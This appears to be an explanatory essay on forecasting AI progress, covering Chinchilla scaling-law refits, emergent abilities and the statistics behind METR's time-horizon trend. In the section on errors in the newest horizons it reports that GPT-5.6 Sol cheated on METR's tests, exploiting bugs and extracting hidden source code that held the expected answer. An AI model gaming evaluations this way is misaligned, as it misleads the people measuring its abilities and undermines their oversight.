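In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to replicate the formula fit. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered data for 240 of the runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. The published constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding. DeepMind's paper gives the data exponent as 0.28, but comments in its source files give 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data term about 13% too large.

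The more serious fault was in how DeepMind's program fitted the constants. It adjusted them step by step until the errors seemed to stop shrinking, but it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made every improvement look tiny, so the search stopped too soon. One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed this.

The same fault explains why the published interval was too narrow. DeepMind had obtained it by refitting the formula to many random samples of the data and measuring how much the answer varied. Since each search for the best fit stopped almost where it began, the answers hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues, using 240 training runs, got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as the published one. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required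 about 50² × 240, or 600,000, runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

Completing the search changed the exponent to 0.51, in line with the other two methods. Under the refitted formula, the optimal ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what DeepMind used, whereas the published constants imply about 70. The replication therefore corrected one calculation and strengthened the main conclusion. A later re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), varied the original method and also found that the practical guidance still held.

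A scaling table can determine the loss much more precisely than the best model size, because the loss hardly changes when one trades size for data near the best division of compute. The published Chinchilla constants gave a very wrong estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters, yet they give a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla itself, close to the 1.97 from the refitted constants. If a developer had used the mistaken ratio and spent the same compute on a model of 37 billion parameters with 70 tokens for each, the loss by the refitted formula would have been 1.978 instead of 1.974.

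A table can also support very different predictions even when nobody has made a mistake. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published scaling tables, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They fitted each in the standard way, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the table.

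Some of that spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two sets of constants, both within 1% of the best fit, that still differed 75-fold. A curve with a low floor and a gentle slope can pass through the same points as one with a high floor and a steep slope, and the two separate only at scales beyond the data.

These factors look enormous partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 50 times as much compute, and under the published constants about 90 times. Two curves that differ little in loss can therefore differ greatly in the compute needed to reach a given loss. It is much safer to forecast the loss from a known amount of compute than to forecast the compute needed for a desired loss.

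### Predictions made in advance

Scaling laws have nevertheless passed some demanding tests. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from much smaller training runs. By then, developers relied on such predictions to avoid wasting money on large runs with disappointing results.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of scaling predictions that outsiders can check. The researchers fitted a formula to models with at most 411 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of two larger models. One had 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on 900 billion tokens, and took 300 times as much compute as all the small runs together. The other had 6.9 billion parameters. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss.

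An error of 0.7% in the loss is larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is a floor that training cannot reduce. At Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, it would be about 5% of the part that training can still reduce. Even so, the prediction is far more accurate than one would expect from cost forecasts for other technologies.

The first of those models was trained on 640 tokens per parameter, over thirty times Chinchilla's ratio. Developers now often train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. The prediction stayed accurate under that change of practice but failed under others. Gadre and colleagues got large errors for many of the models they trained on English web pages and tested on computer code, and scaling became unreliable when a model was trained on only 5 tokens per parameter. A scaling law predicts the results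 of scaling up the same training recipe, so forecasting AI also involves guessing whether developers will keep using that recipe.

### Why scores can jump when loss does not

People mostly want to know what a model will be able to do, but they can't determine that from a predicted loss. If a problem requires ten correct steps in a row, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model never corrects itself, then the model solves the problem with probability p^10.

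| Chance that each step is right | Loss per step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Between the first and second rows, the loss falls by almost 0.6 and the score rises by 35 percentage points. Between the second and third, the loss falls by only 0.1, but the score rises by 55 points. Anyone who recorded only the score would see the models go from solving nothing to solving nearly everything as they got larger. A benchmark of 100 such problems would most likely give the first model a score of exactly zero, with no hint that larger models would be able to solve them.

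Researchers disagree about how much of the abruptness in real results has this cause. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate to Wei and colleagues (2022), who documented "emergent" abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger. Small models do about as well as guessing on such tasks, so their scores can't be used to tell which tasks are about to become easy. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the suddenness comes from the metric. In Gadre and colleagues' summary of the argument, the chance of reproducing a sequence exactly is roughly the chance of getting one token right, raised to the power of the sequence's length, which is the calculation in the table. With a metric that gives credit for each correct token, the same models would improve smoothly.

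The reply shows that smooth improvement can produce a sudden jump in the score. Finding out whether it did so on a particular task requires measuring the separate steps. In some cases, changing the metric removes the jump. In others the jump remains, according to the survey of this literature in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). Even when the metric causes the jump, the jump matters to users, because a program or proof with one wrong step in ten may be useless to them.

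Schaeffer's argument offers forecasters some practical help. If small models are already getting more of the steps right, their progress can give warning of an ability before it appears in the overall score. The warning will be imprecise, though. On a ten-step task, a forecaster who expects each step to succeed 90% of the time will predict a score of 35%, but if the true rate is 93%, the score will be 48%. Small errors like this grow with the length of the task.

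### Single tasks and averages

Gadre and colleagues tried to bridge the gap with a second formula, which converts loss into the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

L is again the loss, and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. A model with a very high loss has an error rate near ε, and the error rate falls as the loss does. The researchers first predicted the loss of the model with 6.9 billion parameters, then put that loss into the formula to predict the model's average error rate on 17 benchmarks. For three versions of the model, each trained on a different collection of web text, the predictions missed by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error rate.

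Predictions for single benchmarks were much worse. They missed by 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and by 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses the sensible continuation of a short description. A miss of 80% could mean predicting that a model would get 45% of the questions wrong when it actually gets 25% wrong.

Averages are easier to predict because the errors on different benchmarks partly cancel. The smallest errors were probably also partly luck. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the models they had used to fit the second formula, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also chosen the 17 benchmarks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model already did clearly better than guessing. This is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it excludes the tasks on which an ability might appear abruptly.

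Lourie and colleagues re-examined all 46 tasks. On 18 of them, or 39%, the score closely followed a straight line once they had transformed the loss with a formula like the one above. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or suddenly shot up.

Lourie and colleagues also found that trends depended on choices that seem minor. To compare models trained on different collections of text, a researcher has to measure their loss on the same text. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions in conversation, one training collection looked better than another when loss was measured on web pages, but worse when it was measured on computer code. They also compared two research groups' results on the same benchmarks. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as scale increased in one group's models, but followed a clean trend in the other's.

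The 39% figure comes from fairly small models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and many of them could hardly do the tasks. Some of the missing trends might appear with a wider range of models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while the other group found one using models with a wider range of losses. The result is therefore better evidence of what a forecaster can predict from smaller models than of how many abilities improve smoothly in the long run. A forecaster who has only the smaller models to go on can't tell which of the apparently trendless tasks will later turn out to have a trend.

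In 2026 Hu and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers who wrote the 39% study, tried to predict scores without a fixed formula. They trained a neural network on the records of many openly available training runs to learn how a model's scores usually change during training. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the model's losses on individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the rest. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that converts loss into a score, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curve the true future losses. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score on a task 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the curve.

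About nine-tenths of the improvement came from using a flexible network and the task's own earlier scores, and the rest came from losses on individual tokens. The average loss, which scaling laws predict, added nothing once the network had the earlier scores. Measurements of a particular ability therefore seem to help more in forecasting that ability than a precise forecast of the loss does.

Such a network can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive training run. It is less useful for predicting what the models of 2028 will do, because it works only once a run has begun, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice tasks. Neither they nor Gadre and colleagues deal with the further training that companies give a model after it has learned from text. METR measures time horizons for models that have had that training and can use tools, so none of these formulas can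 convert a predicted loss into a predicted time horizon.

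## How sound is the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete?

METR measures time horizons by giving skilled people and AI systems the same tasks. Its current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Some take a person a second or two, training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, and a few take more than 20 hours.

To time the tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the models and try to finish as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. Each model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Staff also review runs in which the model may have cheated.

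For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. This is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, in the logarithm of t. METR chooses the h and b that make the model's actual results most probable, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p, as METR sets out in a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions:

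horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. When p = 0.8, (1 − p)/p is 0.25, so 27 = 289 × 0.25^(1/b). Therefore 1/b = ln(289/27)/ln 4, or 1.71, and b is about 0.58.

Because a slope of 0.58 is shallow, the same curve gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%, but a 28% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours. METR doesn't publish the 99% figure. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, it estimates that measuring this figure would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. Even the 80% horizon isn't measured separately, because two numbers determine the whole curve. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve can become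 shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of h against release date for the leading models and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that no earlier step uses the release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

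### The series and its starting date

METR has changed both its tasks and its calculations, so one model can have several published horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes in the January 2026 table, which used the larger set of tasks. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14 and a half hours to 11 hours 59 minutes.

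The table combines METR's figures with rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) and labels each figure as from before or after the correction.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon (95% interval where given) | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 min | after |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 min | after |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 h | after |
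| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min), original tasks | before |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 h | after |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min (5.3 h to 66 h) | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 h | after |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h to over 270 h, depending on the scoring | after |

METR's January doubling times, 196.5 days since 2019 and 88.6 days since 2024, predate the correction and lead to very different forecasts. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, the slower rate gives about 19 hours after one year and about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks, after two. The faster rate gives about 93 hours after one year and about 1,600 hours, or more than nine working months, after two.

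It takes time to tell from new models which rate is right. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, the slower rate implied a task length of about 7 hours and the faster one about 9.6 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is above both, but its interval is wide enough to include them.

The longer record has an advantage, since short windows gave worse forecasts than long ones in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. Its weakness is that the line since 2019 joins measurements from two versions of the test. When METR introduced the larger suite, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

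A change in how models are trained is another reason to think that the pace increased. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, against about threefold before 2024. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Companies started with a small amount of this training and could expand it much faster than their total budgets. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does, so *METR Time Horizons* predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027. If this explanation is right, it supports using the recent trend, but not extrapolating it very far.

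### Errors in the newest horizons

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting: a penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve a little too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, so most of its results are on tasks shorter than the length at which its curve crosses 50%. Flattening the curve moves that crossing to longer tasks. For weak models it moved the crossing to shorter tasks, so the mistake made the trend slightly too steep. But a 20% error in task length is only about a third of a doubling.

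The choice of curve affects the horizon even without the penalty. In a test described in METR's March note, a researcher changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were better than the real ones. This happened because the logistic curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task. When the model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The same change almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

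METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the results. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. So the headline 50% figure is probably too high and the 80% figure too low, and models may be more reliable on short tasks and less capable on long ones than METR's curves imply.

The shortage of long tasks is a larger problem. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, because the failures show where its ability ends. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit on its ability.

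A few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, compared with between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how noisy the measure is. Opus 4.6 could have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the model is also strong on similar tasks elsewhere.

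METR's published intervals allow for this. METR calculates them by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. According to its January note, the intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the newest models, and it was unclear whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models attempt the same tasks and an unrepresentative selection affects them all similarly.

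The intervals do not account for errors in the human completion times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. METR estimates in its March note that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

Errors of this kind make the strongest models look better than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include more than their share of overestimates. A task recorded at 20 hours may really take 10 and have had slow testers. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

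Another correction goes the other way. METR ignores people who failed a task because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The author is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the code is public and others can check it.

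METR (2026) could not reliably estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating than it had seen from any public model tested with the same basic software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success raises the estimated horizon, counting it as a failure lowers it, and discarding it loses information about the task. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the upper figure comes from extending a fitted curve far past the data.

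METR had already warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) used five other tests, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. Newsroom America describes the human times for the longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues as estimates. Using estimates is understandable, since paying several engineers to spend weeks on one task is expensive, but it makes errors in human times more important than before.

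### Errors in the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If METR's testers all worked half as fast as they should have, every horizon would be double its true value. On a logarithmic chart, all the points would move up by the same distance, and the slope of the line would stay the same.

Errors in a few early points also have little effect on the trend over a long period. METR's January note gives the example of GPT-2, from February 2019, whose true horizon might be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Opus 4.5, released 81 months later, has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Reaching that takes about 15 doublings from 0.5 seconds or 12.5 from 3 seconds, which is one doubling every 5.4 or 6.5 months. A sixfold uncertainty about GPT-2 therefore changes the doubling time by only about a fifth, even in this crude calculation from two points.

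ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. Allowing for uncertain human times, failed attempts and guessed values changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as testers differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Errors that grow with task length would distort the slope of the trend. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR estimated how long they take. If those estimates are systematically too high, the newest models' horizons are overstated by more than the older ones', and some of the acceleration in 2025 is not real. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. Those testers would finish faster than an average professional, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and the trend would look too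 slow. METR has not published the data needed to test this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for them.

From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 in 21 months, doubling about every 6.3 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it rose from 40 minutes to about 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is only 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the second doubling time becomes 4.7 months, which is still shorter than the first. This calculation ignores any error in o1's horizon, but it suggests that the speed-up is probably real and that its size is very uncertain.

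### What equal steps on the chart mean

METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the shape of the relation from the data, requiring only that longer tasks not become easier on average.

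Difficulty rose roughly in a straight line over most of the range of task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task in the suite is not much harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some task families and predicted results on the others, their predictions were better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. The two methods give almost the same horizons for the strongest models.

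This leaves the main trend intact, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes, and METR's published horizons follow that score almost perfectly. METR's chart therefore works well as a scale of ability on these tasks, but its labels in minutes are less trustworthy between 2 and 30 minutes.

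The flat stretch matters more for extrapolation. Nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay linear. If month-long tasks turn out to be barely harder for AI than week-long ones, a small improvement in models could raise horizons from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

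Very long horizons are also hard to define. None of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a person, as most months-long projects do. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone, which can't be determined from the existing tasks. METR also warns that an AI that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks isn't necessarily reliable enough to be given such tasks, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

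### Whether other series agree

The reanalyses by Nguyen and Fithian and by ErnestScribbler use METR's own results, so they test its calculations but can't show whether another set of tasks would give the same trend.

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes closer to a second measurement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it to combine many benchmarks, each of which is informative for only a short time before the best models saturate it. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

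score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale, because other models were scored on the benchmarks used for both. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or the time humans take on tasks.

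On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models had improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues then compared capability with METR's horizons and got this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The conversion gives time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, both close to METR's values. By this conversion, an increase of 0.55 a year means the time horizon doubles every four to five months.

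Epoch AI's public index uses the same method with different units. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. METR's series also sped up from about 2024. Errors in METR's human task times can't explain both accelerations, because Epoch AI's index doesn't use human times.

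The agreement is weaker evidence about how fast AI is becoming more useful at work. Both series test largely the same models from the same few companies, mostly on tasks that have definite answers. As METR wrote in its January note, any task a program can score can also serve as training material. If companies train heavily on such tasks, both series will rise faster than usefulness at work does and still agree with each other.

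The index is now part of a dispute about whether progress has sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The case depends heavily on unreleased models, and thezvi accepts that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. If the earlier period includes fewer unreleased models, that difference alone could produce part of the apparent speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

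METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons across several fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Those in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At one doubling every 196.5 days, that gap is a delay of about three to three and a half years. Time horizons hardly make sense in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that, for video understanding, how long a task takes people was a poor guide to whether AI would succeed, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work.

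The rate also depends on what a model may do during the test. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks from different fields to estimate horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and such horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. The benchmarks differ from METR's, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the growth on METR's chart comes from written reasoning and tools. A forecast of that growth has to assume that these will keep improving too.

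The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a separate series on cybersecurity tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports progress on those tasks above the earlier trend. It also gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, but that estimate comes from METR's own data. The cyber tasks are new evidence, but they come from a field that METR's suite already covers and where a program can usually check success.

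The companies' own records of everyday work differ most from METR's tests. Naam converts Epoch scores into METR's units and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would make the internal horizon about 12 minutes, and he finds that the gap widened between June and October. But his 26.7 hours is far longer than the longest 80% horizon METR had published by May, which was 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview. OpenAI's 12 minutes would be about a fifteenth of that, though for a different model.

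## Can the data tell steady growth from growth about to level off?

METR's trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means that time horizons have grown exponentially. They can't keep doubling forever. If growth slows gradually as it nears some limit, the curve will be S-shaped. Anyone planning for the next few years would like to know from the measurements whether that slowdown is close.

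METR uses a logistic curve to relate success to task length. The same kind of curve can describe growth over time:

quantity at time t = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

C is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and m is the date of the inflection, when the quantity is at half its ceiling and rising fastest. Long before m, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 added to it that the formula is approximately C × e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth.

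The logistic is below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. When the exponential is at 5 hours, a logistic with a ceiling of 100 hours is at 4 hours 46 minutes, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is at 4 hours 59 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the larger gap is a delay of only nine days. Both gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's horizons, which is about a factor of two in each direction. By the time the exponential reaches 500 hours, the two logistics are at 83 and 333 hours.

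The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general version of this point in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit the observations, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. Hume had asked why we should expect any pattern to continue, and Goodman added the problem of choosing which one. Most people dismiss grue as contrived, but the logistic is harder to dismiss because growth in nature and technology often levels off.

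A computer will often report a ceiling anyway when someone fits a logistic to early data. Suppose a horizon is 1 hour in one year and 3 hours in the next. The ceiling of the logistic through these points depends on the third year's value:

| Horizon in the third year | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 7 hours | 15 hours |
| 8 hours | 33 hours |
| 8.5 hours | 69 hours |
| 9 hours | none, because the growth is exactly exponential |

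A difference of about 20% in one measurement moves the ceiling from 15 hours to 69. METR's March 2026 correction changed some recent horizons by about 20%.

### A ceiling of three and a half hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid (logistic curve) to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. METR had considered a sigmoid in its original paper and found that the inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it in the past, at June 6, 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27 on these data, against 340 for METR's exponential.

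That comparison is weak, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the raw horizons, where the largest values dominate. On METR's original tasks, the horizon was 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 10% adds about 300 to the sum of squared errors, whereas predicting half of GPT-4's adds about 7. METR's mean squared error of 340 over 15 models totals about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes could produce.

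METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so that a twofold error counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes. Their result for a more flexible exponential model suggests how much the choice of what to fit matters. That model can come very close to METR's curve if one of its terms is near zero, but its error was 2,875, over eight times METR's. A flexible model shouldn't fit much worse than a special case of itself, but this one did because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks and then scored it on a different measure.

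They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also scored every curve on the same points they had used to fit it, and the sigmoid has three adjustable constants while the exponential has two.

Newer models make the missing test possible. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, here June 2025, and models released on either side of that date give an estimate of that value. On the original tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists horizons of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Interpolating gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point and a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

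Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. METR had published that figure before Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, but the paper's data ended one model earlier. The figure alone wouldn't have settled whether growth was about to level off, because its 95% interval began at 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours, and METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

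METR measured these two models on its newer tasks, which give somewhat longer horizons. Switching to them raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the single sigmoid's ceiling by 55% brings it to about 5.3 hours. That is level with the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and a third of the lower limit for Mythos, so the sigmoid is still wrong by a wide margin.

### Several S-curves in a row

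Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model, which is more plausible:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from a model's size, its training data and its general training. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through problems in writing, and the formula includes it only for models trained this way. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

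Technologies have followed this pattern before. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines. Each generation improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last topped out at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

For AI, though, the two-part model assumes a plateau because both of its components must level off, so the data can affect only the date. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model has to flatten without another breakthrough, and that deciding whether to expect one takes knowledge of the field. The June 2026 inflection is also an extrapolation, over six months beyond the last AI model in their data.

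The two-part model has done badly so far, though this test is rougher. According to CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations*, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and other recent models reached their horizons one to three months ahead of METR's seven-month trend. That puts the trend at about three hours in February 2026 and between four and five hours in June. If base ability has nearly stopped growing, the two-part model should level off at no more than twice its June value, or roughly ten hours, but the Mythos result from March is higher. The two-part model was therefore too low, but so was METR's original exponential, which the two-part model had been built to match over this period.

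Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to highlight how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They considered continued exponential growth plausible. A later version of their paper, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their analysis supports the claim of fragility much better than the claim in that title.

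The newer measurements rule out a ceiling near three and a half hours, but not one at 100 or 1,000 hours, because a logistic curve with such a ceiling would still be close to an exponential through most of the data. Measurements near the limit of METR's task set can't confirm the exponential either. Doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 gives about 40 hours in September. A logistic with a 30-hour ceiling would be well below that by then, but the task set has nothing longer than 30 hours, so measurements on it could hardly distinguish the two curves.

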